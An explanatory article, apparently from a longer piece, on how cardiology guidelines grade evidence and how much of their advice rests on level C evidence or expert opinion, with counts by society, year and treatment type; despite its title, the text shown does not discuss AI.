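# How much clinical guidance rests on expert opinion, and what that means for AI safety guidance

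## How guidelines grade evidence and advice

A clinical practice guideline is a document in which a medical society or public body advises doctors on how to prevent, diagnose or treat a condition. It consists of individual recommendations and text explaining them. Many of these bodies print a grade beside each recommendation to show what kind of evidence supports it. Counting the grades shows how much official medical advice rests on good trials and how much on the judgment of the people who wrote it. The same question matters in any field that has to give advice before trials exist, including AI safety. Cardiology is a good place to begin because cardiologists have run many large trials.

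The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) have jointly written the main US heart guidelines since the 1980s. The *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A writing committee of cardiologists, other clinicians and scientists, methodologists, statisticians and at least one patient or lay member searches the literature, summarizes the main studies in tables and drafts the recommendations. After outside reviewers comment, the committee votes anonymously on every recommendation, though members with relevant industry ties don't vote. A recommendation passes if more than 75 percent accept it; before the 2026 edition, the threshold was 51 percent. If the committee can't agree after three rounds of voting, it drops the recommendation and publishes no minority report, so readers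 see only the recommendations that passed and don't learn where the panel split.

Guidelines are not law. Doctors may depart from them but should justify and record any departure, as Tustumi, Calthorpe and colleagues (2026) note in *Reviews, expert opinions, consensus statements, position papers, protocols, and evidence-based guidelines*. Still, health systems turn the best-supported recommendations into measures of how well doctors practice, and sometimes tie payment to those measures.

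### Why a randomized trial counts for more

In an observational study, researchers compare people who were treated differently for reasons the researchers did not control. Suppose doctors give a new heart drug mostly to patients who look fit enough to tolerate it. Those patients will probably outlive the others even if the drug does nothing, and anyone who simply compares the two groups will attribute the difference to the drug. This is called confounding, which occurs when another factor, here fitness, affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare afterwards.

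A randomized trial avoids the problem by assigning the drug at random. The two groups then have a similar mix of fit and frail patients, and they are also similar in traits that nobody thought to measure. If one group does better, the cause is either the treatment or luck, and in a large trial luck is an unlikely explanation.

Researchers can correct for some confounding after the fact, for example by comparing treated patients only with untreated ones who looked equally likely to get the treatment. But they can match patients only on characteristics that someone recorded. Two examples in the ACC/AHA manual show how much such corrections matter for a grade. A registry (a running record of patients) that covers 30,000 people and uses this kind of matching can count as moderate-quality evidence. A registry report on 231 patients who took two drugs together, with no good statistical correction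 for how doctors chose them, gets a lower grade.

Trials, too, can be poorly designed or carelessly run, and Otto and colleagues don't give the top grade on the basis of a single trial, however large.

### Two grades for each recommendation

ACC/AHA panels give every recommendation two separate grades. The level of evidence describes the studies. The class of recommendation describes how firmly the panel advises something. These are the levels in the 2026 manual, where a meta-analysis means a statistical analysis that pools several studies:

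| Level | What stands behind the recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | High-quality evidence from more than one randomized trial, meta-analyses of high-quality trials, or at least one trial plus high-quality registry studies that agree with it |
| B-R (randomized) | Moderate-quality evidence from one or more randomized trials, or meta-analyses of such trials |
| B-NR (nonrandomized) | Moderate-quality evidence from well-designed, well-run observational or other nonrandomized studies, or meta-analyses of them |
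| C-LD (limited data) | Studies, randomized or not, with limitations in their design or execution |
| C-EO (expert opinion) | A consensus of experts, from clinical experience |

The classes run from I to III (1 to 3 in the current manual). In class I the benefit far outweighs the risk, and the panel writes that doctors should use the treatment. In class IIa the benefit still clearly outweighs the risk, and the usual phrase is "is reasonable". In class IIb the benefit only slightly outweighs the risk, and the phrase is "may be reasonable". In class III the panel advises against the treatment because it either brings no benefit or does harm.

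Older guidelines defined the classes a little differently, which affects any count that includes them. *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tricoci, Allen and colleagues, 2009) gives the definitions used at the time. Class I meant there was evidence "and/or general agreement" that a treatment works, so expert agreement could put a recommendation in class I without much evidence. Class II meant that the evidence conflicted or that opinion was divided.

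For example, the societies recommend drugs called SGLT2 inhibitors for patients who have symptoms of heart failure and whose hearts pump out too small a share of their blood with each beat. They recommend the drugs to reduce hospital stays for heart failure and deaths from cardiovascular disease, whether or not the patient also has type 2 diabetes. The recommendation's class of 1 means doctors should give the treatment, and its level of A means several good trials support it.

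The strength of a recommendation often doesn't match the quality of its evidence, and the societies don't expect it to. The American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendations and Level of Evidence to Clinical Strategies* (2019) allows any class to be paired with any level, and warns that level C evidence does not make a recommendation weak. Many important questions are not suited to trials, though doctors may still agree on the answers. For example, researchers would not withhold chest compressions from randomly chosen people in cardiac arrest to test whether compressions work.

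The 2026 manual puts some limits on this freedom. A panel needs evidence better than level C to label a treatment harmful. Advice that rests on expert opinion doesn't have to cite a study, but it needs unanimous or nearly unanimous support. The committee also has to agree that the recommendation is essential and not just worth mentioning in the text.

### Level C is wider than expert opinion

Level C in ACC/AHA guidelines has always covered more than expert opinion, though people who summarize the grades often treat the two as the same. When ACC/AHA introduced levels of evidence in 1998, it used three letters, with no subdivisions. Level A meant several randomized trials or meta-analyses, and level B meant a single randomized trial or nonrandomized studies. Level C included "expert opinion, case studies, or standards of care", so a recommendation backed by a handful of documented cases got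 the same letter as one backed by none. The confusion is understandable, since even Tricoci and colleagues at one point describe level C as advice that lacks supporting evidence.

In 2015 the societies split level B into B-R (randomized) and B-NR (nonrandomized), and level C into C-LD (limited data) and C-EO (expert opinion). Only C-EO is strictly expert opinion. C-LD can include randomized trials with serious limitations and studies of how the human body responds to a treatment. One of the manual's examples is a retrospective study of 139 pregnant women at a single hospital who had a procedure to correct an abnormal heart rhythm, which is weak evidence but more than a consensus of experts.

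To show authors the format, the manual also includes a sample recommendation that people at raised risk of heart failure should keep their blood pressure below 130/80. It is graded class 1 and level C-LD, yet the explanatory text beneath it describes a large randomized trial in which patients aimed for a systolic pressure (the upper number) below 120. Readings in an ordinary clinic tend to run 5 to 10 points higher than readings under research conditions, so the recommendation's 130 approximates what the trial tested. The sample isn't a judgment about blood pressure, but it shows that a level C recommendation can have a large randomized trial behind it.

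In guidelines that don't subdivide level C, the share of recommendations at that level is the most that could rest on expert opinion alone. The true share is lower, but readers can't tell from the grade how much lower.

Even an explicit "expert opinion" label is a poor guide to the evidence a panel had. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* (Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues, 2017) examined 69 guidelines from many fields that used the term. Of their 2,390 recommendations, 907 carried the label, and for 91 percent of those the panel gave no reason for using it. Most of the evidence cited was extrapolated from studies of other questions (40 percent from randomized trials and 38 percent from observational studies). No recommendation was explicitly described as resting on the panel's clinical experience alone, but I would not put much weight on that finding, since the panels rarely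 explained the label at all.

### GRADE and the certainty of evidence

Outside cardiology, many guideline writers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They include the World Health Organization and NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England's health service. GRADE also rates evidence and advice separately, with the certainty of the evidence rated as high, moderate, low or very low, and the recommendation as strong or weak. It allows strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence only in a few defined situations.

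Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council sets out the ratings in NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*. High certainty means that the raters are very confident the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate it is probably close but could be substantially different, at low it may well be substantially different, and at very low it probably is. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then look for five kinds of trouble:

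- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, when studies disagree by more than chance would explain
- indirectness, when the studies answer a somewhat different question
- imprecision, when the numbers are too small to pin the effect down
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results probably went unpublished

Most of these can lower the rating by one or two levels, and publication bias lowers it by one. Raters can also raise the rating of observational evidence in some circumstances. They rate each outcome, such as death or bleeding, separately, and the overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. The process requires judgment, and NHMRC advises that two people rate independently and then compare their ratings.

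Much advice depends on indirect evidence. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question a panel wants to answer and the studies it has. For example, the people studied may differ from the people the advice is for. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. After the omicron variant took over, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized it far less well, but nobody had run a trial in patients with the new variant. The WHO panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and issued strong recommendations against the drugs.

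Evidence can also be indirect because it comes from a different treatment or test. MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, a help page for guideline writers, uses colonoscopy as an example. Trials of another screening test, which looks for blood in the stool, provide indirect evidence about whether colonoscopy prevents deaths from colon cancer.

Evidence can also be indirect because trials measured a different outcome from the one that matters to patients. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a review of randomized trials of two procedures for a narrowed heart valve. Patients want to know whether their symptoms will return over the long term, but the trials instead measured the area of the valve opening at 30 months. The reviewers lowered the rating to very low because of this indirectness, along with imprecision and inconsistency. The older ACC/AHA definition of level A required evidence from multiple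 randomized trials or meta-analyses, but did not require the trials to answer the question directly, so a level A in an older guideline does not guarantee high certainty in GRADE's sense.

A mismatch doesn't always justify a lower rating. Guyatt and colleagues point out that treatments seldom work very differently in, for example, older and younger patients, so a difference in age often matters little. They also think panels are too quick to declare that no evidence exists. A panel writing about children may be able to use trials in adults.

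### How to count the grades

Researchers take a set of guidelines, copy down the grade beside each recommendation and add up the results. Tricoci and colleagues stress that the people who did this for their study made no judgments of their own about the evidence. This makes the count easy to repeat, but any errors the panels made carry over into it. The count also gives advice for millions of patients the same weight as advice for a rare syndrome.

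There are two common ways to report the result. The pooled share is the percentage of all recommendations taken together. The median share is the middle value of the percentages for the separate guidelines. They can differ a good deal, as in this invented example:

| Guideline | Recommendations | At level A | Share at level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Y | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Z | 40 | 10 | 25% |
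| All three | 400 | 28 | 7% pooled, 20% median |

Guideline X supplies three quarters of the recommendations and lowers the pooled share to 7 percent. The median counts each guideline once, so it is 20 percent. Tricoci and colleagues reported medians because real guidelines differ in length by this much or more. One guideline they counted had 48 recommendations and another had 422. The pooled share better measures how likely a randomly chosen recommendation is to have strong evidence behind it, while the median describes a typical guideline. The medians for levels A, B and C may not add up to 100 percent, because the middle guideline for one level may not be the middle guideline for another.

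## Cardiology guidelines counted three times

In 2009, 2019 and 2025, research teams published counts of the levels of evidence in the main heart guidelines. Between 8 and 14 percent of the recommendations carried level A and between 36 and 55 percent carried level C, depending on the society and the years.

The 2009 count by Tricoci and colleagues covers only the United States. Staff at the American College of Cardiology reviewed every ACC/AHA guideline issued from 1984 to September 2008, a total of 53 guidelines on 22 topics with 7,196 recommendations. The societies had since replaced many of these guidelines, and the early ones did not give levels of evidence, so the figures on evidence come from the 17 guidelines still current in September 2008, 16 of which gave levels.

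Ten years later, Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) repeated the count in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* and added the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), which writes Europe's main heart guidelines. One reviewer copied the grades from 26 ACC/AHA and 25 ESC guidelines current in February 2019, and another checked them. Robert Califf and Sidney Smith had also worked on the 2009 count.

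Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, tracked the grades from year to year. They included all full guidelines with at least 20 recommendations that the same societies published between January 2013 and September 2024, even those since replaced. This gave them 76 guidelines, 47 from the ESC and 29 from ACC/AHA.

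These are the pooled results:

| Count | Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricoci and colleagues, ACC/AHA | 16 | 2,711 | 314 (11.6%) | 1,246 (46.0%) |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, ACC/AHA | 26 | 2,930 | 248 (8.5%) | 1,217 (41.5%) |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, ESC | 25 | 3,399 | 484 (14.2%) | 1,862 (54.8%) |
| Gomes and colleagues, both | 76 | 10,923 | 1,535 (14.1%) | 5,023 (46.0%) |

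The rest are at level B, except for 62 recommendations in the 2009 count that had no level, all from a guideline on exercise testing. Without them, the 2009 shares would be 11.9 percent at level A and 47.0 percent at level C.

### Reading the counts together

The table's earliest and latest counts, which put level A at 11.6 and 14.1 percent, are hard to compare because their samples are very different. About two thirds of the recommendations in the latest count are European, and European panels give level A more often. If each society gave level A at its 2019 rate, a sample with that mix would have 12.4 percent at level A. Gomes and colleagues found no trend within the twelve years they studied.

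In the guidelines from 2024, the last year covered, 16.2 percent of recommendations were at level A. That is a little above the average, but figures for one or two years probably depend a good deal on which topics the societies were revising. In the 2019 count, for example, 5.7 percent of recommendations in the newest US guidelines (2017 and 2018) were at level A, against 9.5 percent in the older ones. In Europe, the newest guidelines had the higher share, 17.4 percent against 12.8 percent.

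The US share fell from 11.6 percent in 2009 to 8.5 percent in 2019. Part of the fall may come from a change in topics. The 2019 set included a guideline on adults born with heart defects, a field with few trials, and the 2009 set had nothing comparable. Comparing each guideline with its earlier edition is a fairer test.

Level C has become less common in US guidelines. It made up 46.0 percent of recommendations in the 2009 count, 41.5 percent in the 2019 count and about 36 percent in the 2025 count. Gomes and colleagues give the 2025 share as 34.9 percent, but they report 1,261 ACC/AHA recommendations at level C and 2,260 at levels A and B, which works out to 35.8 percent. The counts are probably right and the percentage is a slip, because their European figures are consistent with their overall totals.

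Strong recommendations (class I), which tell cardiologists what they should do, have somewhat better evidence behind them, but most still fall short of level A. In 2009, 245 of 1,305 class I recommendations (19 percent) were at level A, and 481 (37 percent) were at level C. Ten years later, level A accounted for 14 percent of class I recommendations in the US guidelines and 22 percent in the European ones. So roughly four in five class I recommendations did not have several good trials behind them.

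The averages also hide large differences between topics. In the 2009 count, the heart failure guideline had the highest share at level A, with 34 of 129 recommendations, while the guideline on diseased heart valves had 1 of 320. One reason is that heart failure is treated largely with drugs and valve disease largely with operations. But even the heart failure guideline had 70 recommendations at level C, more than half its total. In 2019, valve disease and inborn heart defects still had the lowest shares at level A, with 2.0 percent in the US guidelines and 2.5 percent in the European ones.

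Level A recommendations are concentrated in some guidelines, so the typical guideline has a smaller share of them than the pooled figures suggest, especially in Europe. In 2019, the median share was 7.9 percent for ACC/AHA guidelines and 9.1 percent for ESC guidelines, a much smaller gap than between the pooled shares of 8.5 and 14.2 percent. In a quarter of the US guidelines, less than 1 percent of recommendations were at level A.

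### Why the share at level A did not rise

Research on heart disease grew a great deal over these years, so it may seem odd that the share at level A stayed where it was. One possible explanation is that guidelines grew too. Suppose a guideline has 100 recommendations, 12 of them at level A. Over the next few years trials settle six more questions. Meanwhile companies bring out new devices and doctors begin treating patients they once thought too frail, so the panel adds advice on these matters as well, most of it with little evidence:

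| Level | First edition | Added | Second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (12%) | 6 | 18 (12%) |
| B | 40 (40%) | 14 | 54 (36%) |
| C | 48 (48%) | 30 | 78 (52%) |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The number of level A recommendations has grown by half, but their share is still 12 percent, and the share at level C has risen. A reader who looked only at the percentages would think research had made no progress.

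Fanaroff and colleagues point out that a successful trial can itself raise some of the new questions that guidelines cover. If a trial shows that a new drug prevents strokes, the panel will also want to advise on how to adjust the dose for people with kidney disease, when to stop the drug before surgery and what to do if the patient bleeds. The trial may offer little evidence on these questions, so it would lead to one recommendation at level A and several at lower levels.

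This explanation fits the period up to 2008 well. Tricoci and colleagues compared the first and latest editions of 12 guidelines and found that the number of recommendations grew 48 percent, from 1,330 to 1,973. The guideline on opening narrowed heart arteries with a catheter went from 69 recommendations to 136, and the one on ultrasound imaging of the heart went from 116 to 333. Only six guidelines had evidence levels in both an earlier and a current edition. In those, the median increase was 6 recommendations at level A, 13 at level B and 24 at level C. The sample is small and consists of the guidelines that the societies revised most often, but the pattern is close to the invented example.

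Fanaroff and colleagues had more to work with. They found 16 current guidelines from each side of the Atlantic that had an earlier edition to compare:

| | ACC/AHA, earlier | ACC/AHA, current | ESC, earlier | ESC, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total recommendations | 3,154 | 2,159 | 2,112 | 2,447 |
| Median number at level A | 10.5 | 11.5 | 26 | 21 |
| Median share at level A | 11.7% | 9.0% | 17.6% | 15.1% |
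| Median share at level B | 41.9% | 51.0% | 33.4% | 31.7% |
| Median share at level C | 51.9% | 36.7% | 48.0% | 49.3% |

Growth in the number of recommendations can't be the main reason the share at level A stayed flat after 2008. If it were, the newer editions would have more recommendations overall and clearly more at level A. The US guidelines lost almost a third of their recommendations. Their median number at level A rose by just one, and in 10 of the 16 pairs the earlier edition had more at level A. The European guidelines grew by 16 percent, but their median number at level A fell.

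Another possibility is that when a better treatment replaces an old one, the panel drops a level A recommendation about the old treatment and adds one about the new. The total then stays the same even though trials have improved care. Fanaroff and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened, and the US figures are consistent with it. A quarter of the earlier US guidelines had 28 or more level A recommendations, while a quarter of the current editions had 16 or more. The guidelines with the most level A advice seem to have lost a good deal of it, but the totals don't show whether the panels removed outdated advice, merged overlapping items or graded more strictly.

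Comparing individual recommendations avoids part of this problem. Borges do Nascimento (2026) looked at US and European advice on hospital treatment for STEMI, the type of heart attack usually caused by a complete blockage of a heart artery. The levels and classes of matching recommendations barely changed from one guideline to the next. This suggests that once a panel has given a recommendation a low level, it rarely gets the evidence to raise it. But heart attacks are only one topic, and the rest of cardiology may not follow the same pattern.

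### How level C gave way to level B

The balance between levels B and C did change in the US guidelines. Fanaroff and colleagues think observational research is probably the main reason. Researchers now have large databases of patient records and better statistical methods for analyzing them, so they can study questions that earlier panels had to settle by judgment.

Removing recommendations may have mattered at least as much. Multiplying the median shares by the total number of recommendations gives a drop from about 1,600 to 800 in level C recommendations and from about 1,300 to 1,100 in level B. This estimate is crude, since medians don't strictly apply to totals, but it suggests that level B's share grew largely because the panels removed so much level C advice. Tricoci and colleagues had warned in 2009 that long guidelines full of uncertain advice make the well-supported parts harder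 to find. Shorter guidelines are easier to use, whether or not the societies were responding to that warning, but deleting a weakly supported recommendation improves the percentages without adding any evidence.

Level B also covers both randomized trials and nonrandomized studies, such as observational ones, where confounding can remain even after careful statistical correction. ACC/AHA panels began to separate the two in 2015. The eight guidelines in the 2019 count that did so had 543 level B recommendations, of which only 144 (27 percent) rested on randomized trials and the rest on nonrandomized studies.

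These figures allow a rough estimate of how much US advice had any reasonably good randomized evidence behind it. If 27 percent of level B recommendations in all 26 guidelines rested on trials, that would be about 390. Adding the 248 at level A brings the total to 22 percent of all recommendations, more than twice the share at level A alone. Nearly four in five would still lack such evidence. The true figure could be different, because the eight newer guidelines may not be typical of the others.

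### Who pays for trials

Tricoci and colleagues blamed the shortage of good evidence mainly on how trials are funded. Companies strongly influence which trials take place, and they want to introduce new products. To win approval for a drug, a company needs to show that it works, which is easiest in patients who don't have several other diseases or take many other medicines. Doctors then have to decide how to use it in older and sicker people.

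Doctors often want to know which of two established drugs is better, or whether a routine part of care does any good. No company stands to earn much from the answer. Tricoci and colleagues describe finding sponsors for trials of such questions as an unresolved problem. US government bodies such as the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans' Administration had paid for some, but apparently from a small part of their budgets. Insurers might also have reason to contribute, since the results would help them decide what to cover.

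Trials were also slow and expensive, which limited how many questions anyone could study and discouraged researchers without company backing. More money might not have solved this. Tricoci and colleagues note that the drug industry had doubled its research spending over the previous decade while the number of new drugs approved in the US had fallen.

This account fits the contrast between heart failure and valve disease. But the counts are only indirect evidence for it, because the researchers recorded each recommendation's level but not who funded the studies behind it.

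Some of the remedies proposed in 2009 were in place by the time of the 2019 count. Partnerships between public bodies and companies were paying for trials of practical questions. Researchers had begun running trials inside existing patient registries, which saves money because the registries already collect much of the data on patients and their outcomes. Specialists had met to agree on which questions needed answers. None of this had raised the share of recommendations at level A. Renato Lopes, a professor of medicine at Duke University who worked on the 2019 count, said in a Duke Health news release that "the chasm between evidence and the need for evidence has not improved."

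That verdict may have come too early. Trials take years, and the societies then need time to revise their guidelines. In the 2009 data, the average gap between editions was 4.6 years for disease guidelines and 8.2 years for diagnostic test guidelines. A trial that began in 2014 had little chance of affecting guidelines current in early 2019. The 2025 count is a better test because it runs to September 2024, and its flat trend makes it harder to attribute the whole problem to delay.

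Even a much better system for running trials would leave some advice untested. Gomes and colleagues give the example of guidelines that tell doctors to look for reversible causes when a patient has a dangerous heart rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart. It's very unlikely that anyone will ever run a trial in which doctors don't look. Advice of this kind will stay at a low level of evidence however much money goes into research, and the counts don't separate it from advice that researchers could test but haven't. So there is no good way to tell from the counts how much higher the share of advice at level A could be.

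### The grades depend on the panels

The researchers in all three studies took the printed levels on trust, so their counts are only as good as the panels' grading.

In 2019 the US and European cardiology societies both had current guidelines on 17 of the same topics. Across these topics, 13.3 percent of the European recommendations were at level A, against 7.5 percent of the American ones, and the European share was higher for 13 of the 17. Yet panels on both sides could read the same trials. Fanaroff and colleagues suggest that the societies interpret trials differently, or that panels hesitate to give level A when all the patients in a trial came from another part of the world. The societies may also choose to make recommendations about different things. The gap of almost six percentage points is larger than any change over time in the US figures.

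Gomes and colleagues also examined how carefully the panels worked, using part of AGREE II, a standard checklist for judging guidelines. That part covers matters such as how a panel searched for studies and chose among them. The ACC/AHA guidelines scored an average of 36 out of 56, and the ESC guidelines 24. A systematic search of the literature was reported in 27 of the 29 ACC/AHA guidelines but only 2 of the 47 from the ESC, which awards level A more freely.

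The European grades may still be right. Specialists may know the important trials in their field without a formal search, and Gomes and colleagues stress that even a low-scoring guideline can be useful to doctors. But without a documented search, readers can't easily check whether a panel missed a trial with the opposite result.

Panels can also give a recommendation a lower grade than the evidence supports. In 2024 the ESC recommended a score for estimating the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, and graded the recommendation level C. According to Gomes and colleagues, an analysis of nationwide patient data could have justified level B or higher. They think closer contact between panels and the researchers who manage such data could move many recommendations from C to B.

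The definitions of the levels have also changed. In the older US guidelines, several randomized trials were enough for level A. The current ACC/AHA manual, by Otto and colleagues, also requires the evidence to be of high quality, so advice based on several mediocre trials might have received level A in 2005 but would now get B-R. Stricter grading could have held down the level A share even if the number of trials behind the advice was growing. Fanaroff and colleagues mention this possibility but could not measure it.

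European level C is also broader than American level C. It can include retrospective studies and registries, while ACC/AHA panels can give level B to a well-run registry study. This may partly explain why level C accounts for about half of European recommendations but only about a third of recent American ones.

Future US counts may look better for reasons unrelated to research. Under the current manual, panels should avoid advice based only on clinical experience whenever possible. General principles, such as involving patients in decisions and working in teams across specialties, now go in a separate document instead of the individual guidelines. Many of these statements would probably have been expert opinion, so removing them should lower the share at level C.

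The counts also leave out some of the best-supported advice. Societies sometimes publish short updates when an important trial appears. The Tricoci and Fanaroff studies both excluded these updates because they cover only part of a topic, and the 2025 study's 20-recommendation minimum would remove many of them. Fanaroff and colleagues accept that excluding them could make the level A share look too low, but argue that it shouldn't affect comparisons over time.

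The percentages also don't show how much of everyday care rests on good trials. A large share of patients may be getting well-tested drugs that take up only a few lines in a guideline. But uncertain advice can also affect many people. Tricoci and colleagues cite a US registry in which more than 115,000 procedures to open heart arteries with a catheter, nearly 30 percent of the total, were done for reasons that the guidelines placed in class II, where evidence or opinion was divided.

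### How much is expert opinion proper

Level C includes recommendations based on weak studies as well as those based only on expert opinion. Gomes and colleagues nonetheless write that 46 percent of recommendations were "based solely on expert opinion", and Fanaroff and colleagues describe level C in much the same way. The share that rests on opinion alone can be calculated only from guidelines that label opinion and weak studies separately.

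Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, collected 12 such ACC/AHA guidelines, published between 2013 and 2021. Their main question was how often panels give firm advice on weak evidence, but their tables also answer this one:

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
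| High quality | 98 | 7% |
| Moderate quality | 832 | 58% |
| Low quality, but with some studies | 304 | 21% |
| Expert opinion | 200 | 14% |
| Total | 1,434 | 100% |

Low-quality evidence and expert opinion together account for 504 recommendations, or 35 percent, which is very close to the share at level C in the US guidelines that Gomes and colleagues counted. Only 200 of the 504 were labeled expert opinion, or about one in seven of all recommendations in recent US heart guidelines. That is twice as many as have high-quality evidence, but far fewer than "close to half".

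One of the 200 comes from the 2020 guideline on valve disease. Before a valve procedure, doctors should estimate the patient's individual risks, using online calculators when available, and discuss them with the patient. The panel put this in class 1. A trial of this advice is hard to picture, because half the patients would go into heart surgery without anyone estimating their risk. The same guideline also has advice that is easier to test. For patients over 65 who need a new aortic valve, it is reasonable to choose one made from animal tissue over a mechanical one. That recommendation is at level B.

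Some of the other expert opinions may be similar statements of good practice, which almost everyone accepts and have plenty of indirect support, but Yao and colleagues did not look for these separately. They also relied on the panels' own ratings of the evidence. Ponce and colleagues found in guidelines from many fields that panels using the label "expert opinion" have often drawn on studies of related questions. So 14 percent is better read as the share of advice without adequate direct studies than as the share without any evidence.

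We can only guess what share of recommendations in older US guidelines rested on expert opinion. In the 12 newer guidelines, expert opinion made up 40 percent of the low-quality group. The 2009 count put 46 percent of recommendations at level C, so if the same proportion applied, about 18 percent of all recommendations would have been expert opinion. The real number could well have been higher, since panels then had fewer databases and had not yet cut back their level C advice.

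Some current guidelines depend on level C far more than average. In *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines*, Koller and Takács (2026) counted the grades in the ESC's 2025 guideline on heart disease in pregnancy. Of 208 recommendations, 1 was at level A, 21 were at level B and 186, or 89 percent, were at level C. Even so, the panel put 125 of them in class I. Pregnancy is an extreme case, because a treatment may harm the fetus and researchers often can't randomize pregnant women for ethical or practical reasons, but doctors still have to treat them.

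Koller and Takács argue that counting levels alone makes such a guideline look less helpful than it is. They propose a "Certainty Index" that combines the class and level of each recommendation, and the pregnancy guideline scores 79 percent on it. They attribute the high score to the few better-supported recommendations that are also in class I. But only 22 of the guideline's recommendations are above level C, so most of the score probably comes from how firmly the panel chose to advise. Koller and Takács acknowledge that any bias in the panel's judgments carries over into the index.

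The index also doesn't show a doctor what supports a particular recommendation. Some of the 186 recommendations may rest on registries of pregnant patients and others on the panel's experience alone, but the ESC doesn't divide level C, so both kinds are graded C.

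## Drugs, surgery and tests in heart guidelines

The overall shares combine advice on drugs with advice on operations, scans and talking to patients. Heart drugs have much better evidence behind them than heart surgery or imaging, but even so, fewer than one in five drug recommendations is at level A.

The most detailed figures for Europe come from van Dijk, Grobbee and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic breakdown of the levels of evidence*. They sorted the 3,531 recommendations in the 27 ESC guidelines current in May 2019 by the type of action recommended. One author sorted them by hand and another checked a random sample. Fanaroff, Fudim and colleagues (2020), in *Levels of evidence supporting drug, device, and other recommendations*, did much the same for 2,934 recommendations in 29 ACC/AHA guidelines.

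| Kind of advice | ESC recommendations | At level A | ACC/AHA recommendations | At level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,245 | 19.0% | 784 | 14.7% |
| Laboratory tests | 156 | 25.0% | 83 | 16.9% |
| Minimally invasive procedures | 341 | 18.4% | 216 | 6.0% |
| Surgery | 367 | 5.4% | 274 | 2.6% |
| Noninvasive tests and imaging | 378 | 3.7% | – | – |
| Devices | – | – | 366 | 5.5% |
| Lifestyle and counseling | – | – | 162 | 25.9% |

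The two teams defined their categories slightly differently. The US study groups imaging with invasive tests, and less than 8 percent of the recommendations in that group are at level A. It also counts noninvasive treatments as minimally invasive procedures, which may be why that row differs so much between the societies. Otherwise the categories rank in a similar order in the US and European guidelines, so the order probably doesn't come from one society's grading habits.

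The pattern is the same among firm European recommendations for or against an action (classes I and III). About 30 percent of those on drugs and on minimally invasive procedures were at level A, compared with 9.1 percent for open surgery and 8.7 percent for tests of all kinds.

In the US guidelines, drugs account for 27 percent of all recommendations but about 45 percent of those at level A. In the European guidelines, 19 percent of drug recommendations are at level A, compared with 14 percent of all recommendations. So the mix of topics explains some of the low overall figure, but not most of it. Nearly half of the European drug recommendations are at level C, even though drugs are the easiest for researchers to test.

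### Surgeons' guidelines and heart attack guidelines

In *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Valderrama, Gochi and colleagues (2026) counted the evidence levels in 24 guidelines from two US societies for heart and chest surgery. Of 714 recommendations, 52 (7 percent) were at level A, as were 33 of the 332 class I recommendations (10 percent). Half of the guidelines had no level A recommendations. The true share at level A is probably a little lower, because the count left out seven guidelines that relied on expert opinion.

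Of the recommendations about the operation itself, 7 percent were at level A, the same as the average. The share was higher, 14 percent, for care around the time of the operation. Much of that care follows a fixed protocol, which is easier to assign at random than a surgical technique. In the guideline on managing blood loss, for example, 24 percent of the recommendations were at level A. Advice that did not involve an operation had the lowest share, 1 of 74. Valderrama and colleagues conclude that randomized evidence is especially scarce for surgical treatments, but this part of their data doesn't clearly support that.

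The breakdown by disease supports it better. In the guidelines on coronary artery disease and on the aorta, about half of the advice concerns what to do during the operation, and no recommendations were at level A. In the esophageal cancer guideline, little of the advice was about operating, and 44 percent of recommendations were at level A, though that is only four of nine.

The study of heart attack guidelines by Borges do Nascimento and colleagues compares drugs with other treatments for the same emergency. In 26 guidelines published from 1990 to 2023, 21.5 percent of drug recommendations and 13.8 percent of the rest were at level A. Both figures are too low because the totals include recommendations with no level. These made up about a quarter of the 2,139 recommendations, and nearly all came from before the societies routinely graded evidence. Among graded recommendations, the shares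 are about 27 and 18 percent.

Some drugs had far better support than others:

| Treatment or test for heart attack | Graded recommendations | At level A |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs acting on the renin-angiotensin system, which regulates blood pressure | 28 | 24 |
| Beta blockers, which slow the heart | 54 | 23 |
| Opening blocked arteries with a catheter | 316 | 81 |
| Imaging | 97 | 6 |
| Oxygen | 21 | 1 |
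| Painkillers and anti-inflammatory drugs | 19 | 0 |

The same advice can appear in several guidelines and be counted each time, so these are not 28 separate findings about blood pressure drugs. Still, oxygen and painkillers are old, cheap and widely used, yet almost none of the advice on them was at level A. Opening arteries with a catheter is a complicated procedure, and about a quarter of the advice on it was at level A. The strength of the evidence seems to depend less on whether a treatment is a drug than on whether someone had a reason to pay for large trials.

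### Why surgery and tests have fewer trials

In a drug trial, some patients can take a dummy pill that looks like the real one, so neither they nor their doctors know who got the drug. This is called blinding. It matters because patients who know they got the treatment may report feeling better, and doctors who know may rate their symptoms as milder. Blinding is much harder in a trial of surgery, because the surgeon always knows whether the operation was real, and a sham operation means cutting a patient open for no benefit to them.

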